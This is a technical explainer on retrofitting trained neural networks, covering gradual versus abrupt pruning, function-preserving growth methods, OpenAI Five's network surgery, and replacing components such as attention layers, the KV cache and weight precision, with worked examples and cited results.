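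One experiment compared gradual and abrupt ways of removing 16 layers. The gradual version removed the least important layer, trained on 1.8 billion tokens, and did this 16 times in total. The abrupt version removed all 16 layers at once, then trained on the same total of about 30 billion tokens, and it scored higher. Quadrupling the training after each of the later removals brought the gradual version's total to 86.4 billion tokens, but it still scored lower. A single cut also worked better in a smaller-scale test that made the model narrower. It gave a lower loss after 400 training steps than making part of the cut, training for 250 steps, making the rest, and training for another 150.

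Outdated importance scores can ruin a large cut, but recalculating them made no lasting difference in another test. Muralidharan and colleagues cut the width of the residual stream from 6,144 numbers to 4,096, calculating the scores once, twice or four times along the way, without training in between. The loss right after pruning ranged from 5.24 to 5.55, but after retraining on 1.8 billion tokens it was 1.92 in every case.

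A larger reduction, from 15 billion weights to 4 billion (73%), gave the opposite result. Stopping at 8 billion on the way helped. The table compares methods of making the 4-billion model. Muralidharan and colleagues count these methods as equal in computation. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

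| Route to 4 billion weights | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ordinary training | 150 billion | 24.4% | 46.2% |
| One cut from 15 billion, ordinary training | 150 billion | 24.6% | 50.9% |
| One cut from 15 billion, distillation | 100 billion | 37.8% | 51.0% |
| Two cuts with a stop at 8 billion, distillation | 100 billion | 42.5% | 52.0% |

The intermediate stop added 4.6 points on MMLU, but switching from ordinary training to distillation had already added 13. Some of the 4.6 points may also come from extra training, because the equal budgets seem to cover only the last stage and leave out the 8-billion model's own recovery training. A strict comparison would give the single-cut model those tokens as well.

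*Shortened LLaMA* (2024) also reports that the retraining method matters more than whether layers are removed all at once or in rounds, especially after severe pruning. Retraining only a small set of added weights could restore moderately pruned models but worked poorly once more than half of the model had been removed.

With good recovery training, a single cut can produce a competitive model. Muralidharan and colleagues cut the 15-billion-weight model to about 8 billion weights by making it narrower, then trained it on 94 billion tokens, about 1% of what the original had seen. It scored 63.8% on MMLU, compared with 66.6% for the original and 54.7% for an earlier NVIDIA model of similar size trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens. Even 1.8 billion tokens of retraining brought the loss to 2.05 for a narrowed model and 2.16 for one that had lost half of its layers, while a model of similar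 size that started from random weights was still at 3.95.

NVIDIA continued to use single cuts in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024). A 4-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3.1 was trained by distillation on 94 billion tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model on 380 billion. These amounts are small only compared with pretraining, which used more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.

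### The cost of intermediate structures

A gradual schedule uses part of its training on intermediate networks that are later discarded. In the layer experiment, the abrupt version used all 30 billion tokens to train the final 16-layer model. The gradual version used the same total, but only 1.8 billion tokens, a sixteenth, went to the final model. The rest trained models with 17 to 31 layers, which need more computation per token. Over the whole gradual schedule, the model averaged 23.5 layers, so for the same number of tokens, the gradual version did about 47% more computation in the layers of the model it was training.

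What the weights learn from training on intermediate structures may still be useful at the end. But each removal changes the input to the later layers, which then have to readjust. In this experiment they readjusted 16 times, and a single longer adjustment worked better.

The same trade-off determines when to prune during pretraining. Jin and colleagues count computation in proportion to the number of remaining weights, so one step at full size uses as much computation as five steps at 80% sparsity, and a late start uses up the available computation quickly. They compared starting to prune immediately, after a quarter of the computation, and after half of it, at four sparsity levels and two training lengths. Starting after a quarter was best in seven of the eight cases. Starting halfway did the most harm to the sparsest models.

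How long the pruning phase should last depended on the total budget. With the shorter training run, it was best to finish pruning within a quarter of the computation, and with the run twice as long, within half. A larger budget can evidently afford a slower schedule. (The savings were theoretical, because the software still performed the calculations for the removed weights.)

The most efficient pruning schedule depends on whether a trained model already exists. If it does, there is no reason to wait before pruning. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) describes gradual pruning of image transformers that had already trained on 16 billion images. The pruning began immediately and used only 5.6% of the original training budget. But when the compute used for pretraining was also counted, pruning throughout training was at least four times as efficient.

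### When a gradual schedule helps

The best-supported condition for a clear advantage from gradual cuts is that the total change is too large to repair in one go. For scattered weights, this usually means a sparsity above about 80%. The early cuts can still be large. When ETAPS started its schedule for LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity, so that the first cut removed just over half of the weights, the final perplexity at 90% sparsity was 20.61, slightly better than when it started from the full model. Starting at 70% raised the perplexity to 22.48.

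Late cuts need more care than early ones, and a badly shaped gradual schedule can be nearly as damaging as an abrupt edit. A schedule that removed an equal number of weights at each of 32 stages ended at 29.64, losing about two-thirds of the advantage over a single cut. Its last step removed 22% of the remaining weights, while the last step of the standard curve removed almost none.

A network with many spare weights can tolerate a larger cut at once. This would explain why LLaMA-2-7B lost nothing from a single cut to 50%, while the two smaller models did slightly worse with a single cut than with gradual ones. The explanation is tentative because the models also differ in design and training.

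The amount and the quality of the repair matter together. ETAPS trained on only 67 million tokens in total and adjusted about 1% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights. Muralidharan and colleagues had about 450 times as many tokens for their layer experiment, adjusted all the remaining weights and used distillation. Under those conditions, removing half of the layers in a single cut worked better than removing them gradually.

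Gradual schedules do worse than a single cut when the network can recover from that cut and the intermediate stages use up training that the final network needs. For moderate edits with a strong recovery recipe, it therefore makes sense to try the abrupt version first. The GPT-2 normalization experiments don't contradict this, because none of them gave the abrupt edit comparable preparation and tuning.

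## How can new parts be added without disturbing what a network does?

Pruning usually damages a network at first, but new parts can be added without changing the network's outputs. Such function-preserving additions can be made in a single step, even when they are very large. The difficulty comes afterwards, in training the network to use the new parts.

### Wider and deeper networks

*Net2Net* (2015) describes how to widen a layer by copying its units. Suppose a hidden unit has the value 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2 to the next layer. A copy with the same incoming weights also has the value 2. If the outgoing weight is split equally between them, each unit gets 0.3 and contributes 0.6, so the next layer still receives 1.2. With three identical units, each would get a weight of 0.2.

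To deepen a network, the engineer inserts a layer that starts as the identity, which passes on its input unchanged. Each layer also applies a simple nonlinear function, called an activation function, to its results, and the method only works with some of these functions. It works with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers alone, so applying it a second time changes nothing. It doesn't work with tanh, because if the existing layer turns 1 into 0.76, the new layer would turn that 0.76 into 0.64.

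Wei, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Network Morphism*, treat such enlargements more generally. They call the original network the parent, the enlarged one the child, and the function-preserving step between them a network morphism. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix G, two layers can take its place without changing the output as long as their matrices satisfy

F₂ · F₁ = G

Setting F₁ = G and making F₂ the identity is one solution, but it fills the new layer mostly with zeros. Wei and colleagues look for solutions with as few zeros as possible, which they expect to train better. For activation functions such as tanh they use a gate:

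φₐ(x) = (1 − a) · φ(x) + a · x

The added activation starts with a = 1, where it does nothing, and training can then lower a to make it nonlinear.

Both methods save training time. In one *Net2Net* experiment, the starting network had only about 30% of the usual weights in most layers. Once widened to the standard size, it reached the same accuracy as a network trained from random weights, but sooner. Wei and colleagues added three layers to VGG16, an image classifier, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 67.3% to 69.1% within five days. They call this a fifteenfold speed-up over the two to three months VGG16 took to train. That comparison overstates the saving, because the enlarged network also depends on those months of training.

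### Why exact copies are a problem

Gradient descent changes two exact copies in the same way. In the widening example, suppose the loss rises by 1 for every unit of increase in the next layer's input. Both outgoing weights then have a slope of 2, and a learning rate of 0.01 lowers each from 0.30 to 0.28. Because the outgoing weights are equal, the incoming weights of the two copies also have equal slopes. The copies therefore stay identical after every step, and the wider network can't compute anything that the original couldn't. The wider network also trains differently, since its combined outgoing weight has fallen from 0.60 to 0.56, whereas the original weight would have fallen only to 0.58.

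*Net2Net* recommends adding a little random noise to the copies, so the edit preserves the network's function only approximately. The noise is unnecessary if training uses dropout, which switches off random units at each step and so treats the copies differently.

Other methods separate the copies without changing the output. One splits the weight of 0.6 unevenly, into 0.2 and 0.4. Another adds a small amount to one half and subtracts it from the other. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (Painter, 2024) adds new units in pairs that cancel out. Both units have the same random incoming weights but opposite outgoing weights, such as 0.5 and −0.5. The slopes for their incoming weights are then opposite too, so the units start to differ at the first training step.

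Uneven splitting is probably less effective at separating the copies than it looks. Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each slope by its recent typical size. The incoming weights of the 0.4 copy have slopes twice as large as those of the 0.2 copy, but Adam largely cancels this constant factor, so the copies separate slowly. *SPARKLING* (2026) presents a widening method that separates them more strongly. The loss rises briefly after the expansion and then recovers quickly, so a small disturbance may be acceptable if it helps the new units learn something new.

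### Gates that start at zero

In networks with a residual stream, a new block F can simply add its output to the stream through a gate α:

y = x + αF(x)

With α = 0, the block changes nothing, whatever weights it contains. Let e be the slope of the loss with respect to y. The slopes for the new parts are

slope for α = e · F(x)

slope for a weight θ in F = α · e · ∂F/∂θ

At the start, α is zero but F(x) isn't, so the loss has a nonzero slope for α and a zero slope for the weights in F. For example, suppose a block has one weight, F(x) = vx, and its output is y = x + αF(x), with v = 0.5 and x = 1. The desired output is 3, the error e is y − 3, and the loss is ½e². At first y is 1 and e is −2, so the slope is −1 for α and 0 for v. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises α to 0.1. Now y is 1.05 and e is −1.95, so the slope for v is −0.195 and the next step changes v too.

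If v also starts at zero, F(x) is zero, so the loss has no slope with respect to α. Because α is zero, the loss has no slope with respect to v either. Gradient descent therefore changes neither, and the loss stays at 2. The same happens in a larger block if both the gate and the whole last layer of F start at zero. Zeroing either one alone is enough to preserve the function. If only the last layer is zero, that layer learns first, and the earlier layers start learning once it has changed.

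Developers use such gates to give pretrained models new kinds of input. Flamingo, a DeepMind model from 2022, takes a pretrained language model, keeps its weights fixed, and inserts new layers that read image features. It multiplies the output of each new layer by tanh(α), with α starting at 0, so at first the language model works as if there were no images. ControlNet, from 2023, makes an image generator follow a sketch or a body pose. It trains a copy of part of the generator on the control signal and adds the copy's output to the fixed original through layers whose weights all start at zero. The control signal also enters the copy through a layer that starts at zero, but the output layers can still learn because the copy also receives the generator's ordinary input.

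### Why normalization interferes with widening

Copying units can change the output of a normalization layer, because the mean and standard deviation depend on every entry in its input. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-Training* that most earlier methods for growing transformers therefore do not strictly preserve the network's function.

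The list (1, 2, 6) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.16. LayerNorm turns the 6 into (6 − 3)/2.16, or 1.39, before any learned scaling. If an engineer widens the list to five entries by copying the first two, it becomes (1, 2, 6, 2, 1), with a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.85. The 6 now becomes 1.94, about 40% more than before. Adding zeros instead of copies also changes the mean. Copying every entry the same number of times would preserve both statistics, but then the width can only double, triple and so on.

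Yao and colleagues give each entry a mask cᵢ, which is 1 for old entries and 0 for new ones, and calculate the statistics as weighted averages:

μ = Σcᵢxᵢ / Σcᵢ

σ² = Σcᵢ(xᵢ − μ)² / Σcᵢ

They also multiply each entry of the output by its mask. While the new masks are 0, the new weights can have any values without affecting the network. Like the weights in the block with two zeros, these weights have no slope at first. But here a fixed schedule raises the masks to 1, so learning doesn't depend on gradient descent to raise them. New layers work similarly, with a mask that blends the layer's output with its unchanged input.

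In one experiment, Yao and colleagues varied only the number of steps over which the masks rose. They grew BERT-Large, an older language model from Google, in several stages on a small dataset and measured the loss after 10,000 steps. The loss was 3.36 when the masks jumped straight to 1, 3.34 when they rose over 100 steps, 3.25 over 250 steps, and 3.23 over 500, 800 or 1,000 steps. This compares a gradual schedule with an abrupt one fairly directly, though on a small scale. The loss levelled off beyond 500 steps, which fits the tracking bound.

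The masks had a modest effect in full-scale training. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, the grown BERT-Large scored 83.2 with masks and 82.2 without them. A model trained at full size from the start also scored 82.2, but it took 71 hours to train, while the grown models each took 32. Growing the model without preserving its function therefore matched ordinary training in less than half the time. A faster schedule, with several expansions in quick succession, lowered the scores to 79.1 with masks and 77.9 without. The masks apparently helped the network absorb each expansion, but not enough to offset the harm from growing too fast.

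### Surgery on a running agent

The longest record of repeated additions comes from OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it over ten months while the game and the network's inputs and architecture kept changing. Restarting after every change would have taken too long, so they modified the trained network and continued training, which they call surgery. They succeeded more than twenty times, about once every two weeks, though many other attempts failed.

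To add units to an ordinary layer, they gave the new units random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. They also connected new inputs, such as the time until certain creatures would appear, through zero weights. This method did not work when they doubled the network's memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units (raising the total from 44 million to 157 million weights). The memory feeds its output back into itself at every time step, so random new weights would disturb the old units, while zero weights would leave the new units permanently identical. They settled on small random weights, the largest that didn't noticeably weaken the agent's play.

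Some changes altered the game itself, so no choice of weights could preserve the agent's behaviour. Where possible, Berner and colleagues introduced these gradually, starting with 0% of the training games and slowly raising the share to 100%. If the agent's skill dropped, they went back and tried again more slowly. For example, a script had controlled buyback, the action that brings a dead hero back into play. When they gave the network control of buyback in every game at once, it used the action worse than the script had. The agent then adapted its whole strategy, which had been sound, to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill fell. A gradual schedule avoided this by keeping misuse rare until the agent had learned the action.

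The optimizer, Adam, keeps running averages of the slopes and their squares, which are missing or outdated after a network changes shape. A training step that relies on these bad averages can do harm even if the edit itself preserved every output. Berner and colleagues therefore set the learning rate to 0 for the first several hours after each surgery, so that the system could play games and update the averages without changing the weights.

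After the championship, the team trained a new agent, called Rerun, from random weights in the final version of the game. Rerun used about 20% as much computation as OpenAI Five and beat it in over 98% of their games. OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill, so surgery may have left it with some lasting disadvantage. However, Rerun also benefited from everything the team had learned about training settings, so the cause is hard to identify. Surgery still saved a lot of time, since Rerun took two months and twenty fresh starts would have taken about 40 months.

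### Better results from a worse start

Preserving the function doesn't necessarily lead to a better network in the end. Painter widened a small image classifier in three function-preserving ways and then trained it to convergence, reaching accuracies of 69.6% to 69.9%. Widening it with random weights, which disturbs the outputs, gave 70.2%. (These differences are too small to favor any of the methods.)

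*Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) contains stronger evidence. It compares ways of growing a language model from 400 million to 1.1 billion weights. The small model was trained on 10 billion tokens, and each enlarged model on another 97.5 billion. The table lists how much faster each enlarged model learned than one trained at full size from the start, counting the computation used to train the small model.

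| Starting values of the new weights | Speed-up from added depth | Speed-up from added width |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the old weights | 49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned combinations of the old weights | 48.6% | −15.4% |
| Zero | 46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random | −25.7% | −13.8% |

The best method stacks four copies of the small model's layers. Text passes through the same sequence of layers four times, which changes the output considerably. Widening the network by copying preserves its function exactly but did not speed up training. A stacked model with 7 billion weights needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary one reached after 300 billion.

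Stacking's advantage may not come from breaking the function, because stacking also adds depth instead of width. New layers that start at zero should leave the output unchanged, and they did almost as well as stacked ones. A more direct test mixed 20% random noise into the new units' weights after exact widening. After 40 billion tokens, perplexity was 0.27 lower and average accuracy 0.41 points higher than without the noise. A little disturbance seems to help, perhaps because it makes the copied units differ. Stacked models also improved slightly with 20% noise but became much worse with more.

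Stacking more gradually, from 6 layers to 12 and then to 24 with training in between, gave an average accuracy 2.4 points lower than going from 6 to 24 in one step.

Training the small model took only about 2.5% of the total computation, so preserving its exact function mattered little. Its weights were still useful, since stacking an untrained model brought no benefit. Disturbing the function of a fully pretrained model could undo far more training.

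### Two children with the same outputs

Function-preserving methods can also differ from one another. Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, doubled the width of a small transformer with 8.5 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. One of the wider networks, or children, copied the parent exactly by duplicating every unit. Another, the reference-subspace child, held the parent in half of its width and left the other half inactive at first. Both started with practically the same outputs as the parent.

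Unlu trained each child for 16 or 128 steps under two conditions. The deterministic runs used a fixed order of examples and no dropout. In the random runs, the examples were shuffled and dropout switched off 10% of the units. The table shows the average loss of the reference-subspace child during training, minus that of the exact copy, so negative numbers mean the reference-subspace child did better.

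| Parent | 16 steps, deterministic | 16 steps, random | 128 steps, deterministic | 128 steps, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent, after 1,000 steps | 0.0049 | 0.0068 | −0.0310 | 0.0008 |
| First parent, after 2,000 steps | 0.0020 | 0.0056 | −0.0048 | 0.0069 |
| Second parent, after 2,000 steps | 0.0030 | 0.0054 | −0.0044 | 0.0077 |

The exact copy performed better than the other child in every short run and every random one, but did worse in all three long deterministic runs. This is probably because its duplicated units stayed identical when nothing separated them, while training slowly brought the other child's spare half into use. Shuffling cannot separate copies that see the same examples, so if this explanation is right, dropout must have separated them in the random runs. Unlu changed the example order and the dropout together, and offers the explanation only as an interpretation.

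Most of the gaps are under 0.01, and each comes from a single pair of runs on a very small model, so the ranking may not carry over to other models. More generally, when two children have the same outputs at the moment of the edit, those outputs can't predict which child will train better. A short trial wasn't reliable either, since picking the child with the lower average loss over 16 steps would have been wrong in all three long deterministic cases.

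### What preservation guarantees

Immediately after a strictly function-preserving edit, the network gives the same output as before for every input, including untested ones. If the new parts contribute nothing because their outgoing weights or gates are zero, the slopes for the old weights are also unchanged, so the first step of plain gradient descent moves those weights exactly as it would have without the edit. Copying units doesn't guarantee the same first step, as the fall from 0.60 to 0.56 showed.

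Once training resumes, the network's behavior is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. A minimum for the small network is often not a minimum for the larger one, because the new weights add directions in which the loss can fall. As training follows these directions, it can change the old weights too, and abilities that the training data doesn't exercise may fade even while the loss falls.

Flamingo and ControlNet keep the old weights fixed, so setting the new parts' contribution to zero restores the original network exactly, even after training. But the old parts cannot adapt to the new ones.

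These methods don't work for removing parts that the network uses. Berner and colleagues could add inputs to OpenAI Five without changing its behaviour, but they generally could not remove them. The agent kept receiving some inputs, fixed at constant values, long after they had become obsolete.

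## How can one component be exchanged for another by degrees?

Replacing a component is harder than adding one because the old and new components compute different functions, so usually no choice of weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. To make the change gradually, an engineer has to build intermediate networks that are partly old and partly new.

### Blending outputs and swapping at random

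The most direct method is to blend the two components' outputs with a gate, as TaperNorm does for normalization. Later layers then receive a mixture that neither component would produce alone. If the old component outputs 2 for some token and the new one outputs −2, a half-closed gate passes on 0, which may affect the next layer quite differently than either output would.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-of-Theseus*, chose between old and new parts at random instead of mixing them. They compressed BERT-base, a 12-layer language model from Google, to six layers by training one substitute layer for each pair of original layers. For every batch of examples, each substitute replaced its pair with a set probability, so training moved among 64 possible hybrids. The old weights stayed fixed while the substitutes learned. The probability rose steadily to 1, and the six substitutes then continued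 training together.

| How the old layers gave way | Average on eight language tests | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, before training | 77.2 | 43.4 |
| At random, with constant probability | 79.5 | 44.4 |
| At random, with rising probability | 81.2 | 51.1 |

The full BERT scored 82.5 and 54.3. The grammar score was 42.8 when the probability fell during training instead of rising. The first row describes a six-layer model that started with the same weights as the substitutes, so it comes close to an immediate switch.

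The rising schedule helped more on the grammar test than on the other seven tests, where it beat the constant one by only about one point on average. Xu, Zhou and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of settings for the rising schedule but only three probabilities for the constant one, and picked the best of each using the same data on which they report results. The steps also differed in size, since replacing only the first pair of layers lowered the score on one test by 3.4 points, while replacing any other single pair lowered it by 1.1 to 1.4.

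### Turning up the number of loops

Some replacements have a setting that an engineer can raise gradually. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted ordinary language models into looped ones, which pass the text through the same block of layers several times and so can do more computation without more weights. They took TinyLlama, an open model with 22 layers, and kept four layers for the start, eight for the loop and four for the end. They discarded the other six in one step and changed only the number of loops gradually.

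In a smaller looped model made from Llama-3.2-1B, slowly raising the average number of loops from 1 to 32 during training gave a slightly lower loss than training with an average of 32 from the start, for the same number of steps. The advantage was much larger for the same amount of computation.

The difference comes from how much computation each step takes. By the formula McLeish and colleagues use, a training step with 32 loops takes about 8.5 times as much computation as a step with one. Unlike in pruning, the intermediate networks take less computation to train than the final one. This saving is a good reason to use a schedule, even if the schedule does little to protect the model.

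The choice of text had a clearer effect on what the model retained. A looped TinyLlama trained directly on a mixture of web text, instruction data and mathematics scored 32.7% on difficult science questions. Training it first on 26 billion tokens of educational web text raised the score to 37.7%. The same extra text raised an ordinary TinyLlama's score only from 35.2% to 36.5%, so most of the looped model's gain probably came from repairing the edit. The repaired model also solved 51.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 45.2% for the ordinary one.

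### Compressing the attention cache

Attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the text, so long answers need a lot of memory. *Dynamic Memory Compression* (2024) describes a way to shrink the cache in Llama 2. At each token, every head either adds a new entry or merges the token into the latest entry. A number α controls the choice. It starts at 0.0067, so almost nothing merges at first, and an additional loss then raises it until the cache is small enough.

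The method repurposes one entry of each head's keys and one of its queries to calculate α and the merging weights. Setting these entries to zero all at once raised the loss considerably, even though each key in Llama 2 has 128 entries. The developers therefore phased them out over 250 training steps, multiplying both by 1 − t/250 at step t. Attention multiplies queries by keys, so the entries' contribution fell with the square of that factor, to a quarter of its original size after 125 steps.

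The paper also compares a run that slowly raised the target compression from 1 to 2, which halves the cache, with one that set it to 2 from the start. The immediate run's perplexity jumped, recovered, and ended lower than the gradual run's, but its accuracy on the MMLU exam was worse throughout.

The lower perplexity is not very surprising, since the immediate run had more time to train at full compression. The exam result is harder to explain. The paper concludes that avoiding spikes in perplexity is fundamental to retrofitting, which is a lot to infer from one pair of runs. The Llama model that lost half of its weights in a single cut regained most of its accuracy after a far larger spike. Perhaps the large gradients during a spike overwrite knowledge that is rarely needed to predict the recovery text. In that case, perplexity on ordinary text would be a poor guide for choosing a schedule.

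A gradual start can also prepare a model for a later edit. In *Training Transformers for KV Cache Compressibility* (2026), small added networks begin by keeping every token visible and slowly learn to hide some. After training, the model can attend to every token again, but standard methods can now compress its cache more quickly.

### From one-way to two-way attention

During training, *Dynamic Memory Compression* hides an entry by adding log(1 − α) to its attention score. This multiplies the entry's share of attention by 1 − α, before the shares are rescaled to add up to one. An engineer could reverse this process to gradually make causal attention, which excludes later tokens, bidirectional. They would add log t to the later tokens' scores and raise t from 0 to 1.

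Diffusion language models typically use bidirectional attention. They start from a text with many tokens hidden and fill in the gaps, whereas an ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Converting an ordinary model therefore means changing its training task as well as opening its attention. The task has to change as soon as the attention starts to open, because a model that can see the next token while predicting it can copy it, and even a small t would give the model some information about that token.

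*Mixing paradigms* (amorehead, 2026) describes REPR-Align, which avoids the conversion by training a separate diffusion model and aligning its internal representations with those of a pretrained ordinary model. The method reuses what the pretrained model learned without changing its structure, so it provides no evidence on whether opening attention slowly is better than opening it at once.

### Rounding weights to three values

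Quantization replaces precise weights with values from a short list. In ternary quantization, each weight becomes −s, 0 or s, where s is a scale shared by a group of weights. A choice among three values takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.9, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.7. A common rule sets s to their average absolute value, 0.5, divides each weight by s and rounds the result to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. Multiplying by s then gives the new weights 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

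Hugging Face's *Fine-tuning LLMs to 1.58bit* (2024) describes an attempt to convert an existing Llama 3 model this way. Analytics Vidhya's summary of the experiments, *How to Fine-tune LLMs to 1.58 bits?*, reports that the loss started at its normal value of 1.45 in one setting, presumably the one where each weight had its own scale, so rounding changed nothing. With two weights per group, the loss jumped to about 11, close to the 11.8 that would come from guessing evenly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens.

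The team then introduced the rounding by degrees, with a number λ that runs from 0 for no rounding to 1 for full rounding. In the simplest version, the network uses the weight

(1 − λ) · w + λ · rounded(w)

With λ at 0.25, the 0.9 above becomes 0.8. Even so, the loss was very high when training started at that setting. Moving the weights a quarter of the way to their new values evidently caused much more than a quarter of the total change in what the network computed. The team then raised λ a little at every step, in proportion to training progress. The group's page, Hugging Face 1Bit LLMs, lists an 8-billion-weight model trained on such a schedule for 10 billion tokens.

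The weakness of a ramp that lasts for all of training is that the network reaches its final form only at the last step. *An Extra RMSNorm is All You Need for Fine Tuning* (2025) reports that raising λ to 1 by the halfway point and holding it there works better than either a slower ramp or an abrupt change. But it describes normalizing the input to every linear layer as perhaps the most critical measure. Ternary weights apparently work poorly with inputs whose size drifts. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which also starts ternary training from a precise model, reports that warming the learning rate up again at the switch was critical.

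*CAT-Q* (2026) converts a model to ternary weights without a long transition. It uses 512 samples of text, about a million tokens, to adjust the weights and the rounding threshold so that rounding does less damage. The resulting models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, outperform BitNet models of similar size that were trained on 100 billion tokens. The comparison doesn't count the pretraining that produced the original weights, and 100 billion tokens is little by current standards. Still, a well-prepared conversion can evidently produce a working ternary model with very little further training.

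### Replacing attention itself

Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so reading a text twice as long takes about four times as much attention computation. Linear attention keeps a table of fixed size instead and updates it at each token:

S(t) = S(t−1) + φ(k) ⊗ v

Here k and v are the token's key and value, φ is a simple transformation, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first list by every entry of the second. A later token with query q reads from the table by multiplying it by φ(q).

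*Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) replaced every attention layer in several models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The new layers combine mLSTM, a form of linear attention that can forget, with exact attention to the first four tokens and the last 512. A learned gate sets how much each contributes, but it is a permanent part of the new layers and is not used to phase out the old ones.

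The conversion replaces the attention in one step rather than gradually. For the base models, the new parts first trained on 655 million tokens to reproduce the outputs of the attention they were replacing, while the inherited feed-forward weights stayed fixed. All the weights then trained together, on 5 billion tokens for Llama and 20 billion for Olmo. Like the auxiliary loss that Baroni and colleagues used on GPT-2, the first stage makes the sudden change smaller instead of spreading it over time.

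Earlier conversions had often matched the original models on multiple-choice tests but done much worse when they had to write mathematics or code. Hauzenberger and colleagues measured the smallest tolerance at which a converted model matches its original on at least half of the tests. On tests that require written answers, the tolerance was 0 for their Llama model, 0.01 for Olmo, and 1.0 for two earlier conversions. For chat-tuned models, it was 0.02 for Llama and 0.05 for Qwen. This measure is lenient because a model can score 0 and still fail badly on the other half of the tests.

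The remaining weaknesses are mostly in finding facts in long texts and answering difficult science questions. The new layers may not have caused the weak science results. For the chat-tuned models, the researchers trained separate specialists in mathematics, science, code and conversation, then averaged their weights. The combined model did worse at science than the science specialist.

How much a new layer can reuse from the old one depends on its design. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) describes converting Qwen3-4B to use linear attention, starting from the original query, key and value weights. This works for mLSTM and a similar design, Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2, a state-space layer that also carries a fixed-size memory, links two of its gates in a way that has no direct counterpart in attention.

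### Learning from the unedited model

Several of these conversions use self-distillation, with the unedited model as a fixed teacher. The usual measure of the mismatch between the two models' probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the edited model's.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is the next token in the text. If the edited model gives the same probabilities, its divergence from the teacher is 0, so self-distillation doesn't change the model. The ordinary loss is 2.3, and a training step on that loss would raise the third token's probability and lower the other two. These changes largely cancel out over text like that used in pretraining, but not over different text, so the model drifts towards the new text while recovering from the edit.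 Self-distillation reduces this drift.

The distillation loss also fits the theory of continuation better, because the unedited model is by definition at an exact minimum of that loss but often not of the ordinary loss.

In *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression*, Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues (2025) used self-distillation with another method of cache compression. They raised the compression ratio by 1 every 100 steps and reached eightfold compression in 700 steps, while *Dynamic Memory Compression* had needed 44,000. At eightfold compression, the models lost about 3.5 points of accuracy on average. The schedule is steep at first, removing half of the cache in the first 100 steps.

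It is unclear how much of this speed came from self-distillation. The newer method also deletes entries instead of merging them, and it typically leaves an entry readable for another 256 tokens after marking it for deletion. When Łańcucki and colleagues removed this delay, accuracy fell sharply. The delay applies as the model reads a text, so removing it did not test a faster training schedule. They report that distillation is more robust to unfamiliar training text and helps small models most.

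In the pruning experiments of Muralidharan and colleagues, distillation also mattered more than an intermediate stop. But self-distillation is not always necessary, and too much of it can do harm. McLeish and colleagues did not use it. In *BERT-of-Theseus*, random swapping with no distillation loss scored 81.2, compared with 78.5 for plain distillation, although the old layers guided their substitutes indirectly by working alongside them. Hauzenberger and colleagues got worse results from pure distillation than from a mixture of 90% ordinary loss and 10% distillation. They think copying the teacher too closely overconstrained the new architecture.

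Self-distillation is probably worth examining before the exact shape of the schedule, but none of these studies settles the question. Settling it would require training with each of the two losses under both a slow and an immediate change.

### When a blend is gradual in name only

Benjamin Minixhofer, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, considers retrofitting a promising and underrated area of research because it could yield new models and insights into architecture at a small fraction of the usual cost. But a schedule described as gradual may not be. If the old and new architectures are discrete alternatives, the engineer has to invent intermediates between them, and these may be too coarse to help. Blending the final outputs of two whole models, for example, is too coarse to count as gradual.

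An invented example shows the problem with blending final outputs. Suppose the old model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and the new one, still untrained, gives it 0.00001. The blended probability is

p = g · p_old + (1 − g) · p_new

With g at 0.9, the loss of the blend is 0.80, only slightly above the old model's 0.69. With g at 0.1, it is 3.0, and at 0 it is 11.5. If the new model trains on this blended loss, its slopes are the usual ones multiplied by (1 − g) · p_new/p. That factor is about 0.000002 at first and still only 0.0002 when g is 0.1. An optimizer such as Adam would enlarge these slopes, but most of the learning would still come from tokens that the old model predicts badly. The new model also has its complete new structure from the start and never contains any parts of the old model that could help it work.

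Judging by the experiments, fine-grained intermediates are useful but not always necessary. They helped in *BERT-of-Theseus* and protected exam accuracy in *Dynamic Memory Compression*, and the high loss at λ = 0.25 shows that an apparently small step can be coarse. But Hauzenberger and colleagues replaced all the attention layers together, and *CAT-Q* needed almost no transition. In both cases, careful preparation seems to have made the large step manageable. Fine steps can also fail, because the old minimum can vanish along the way.

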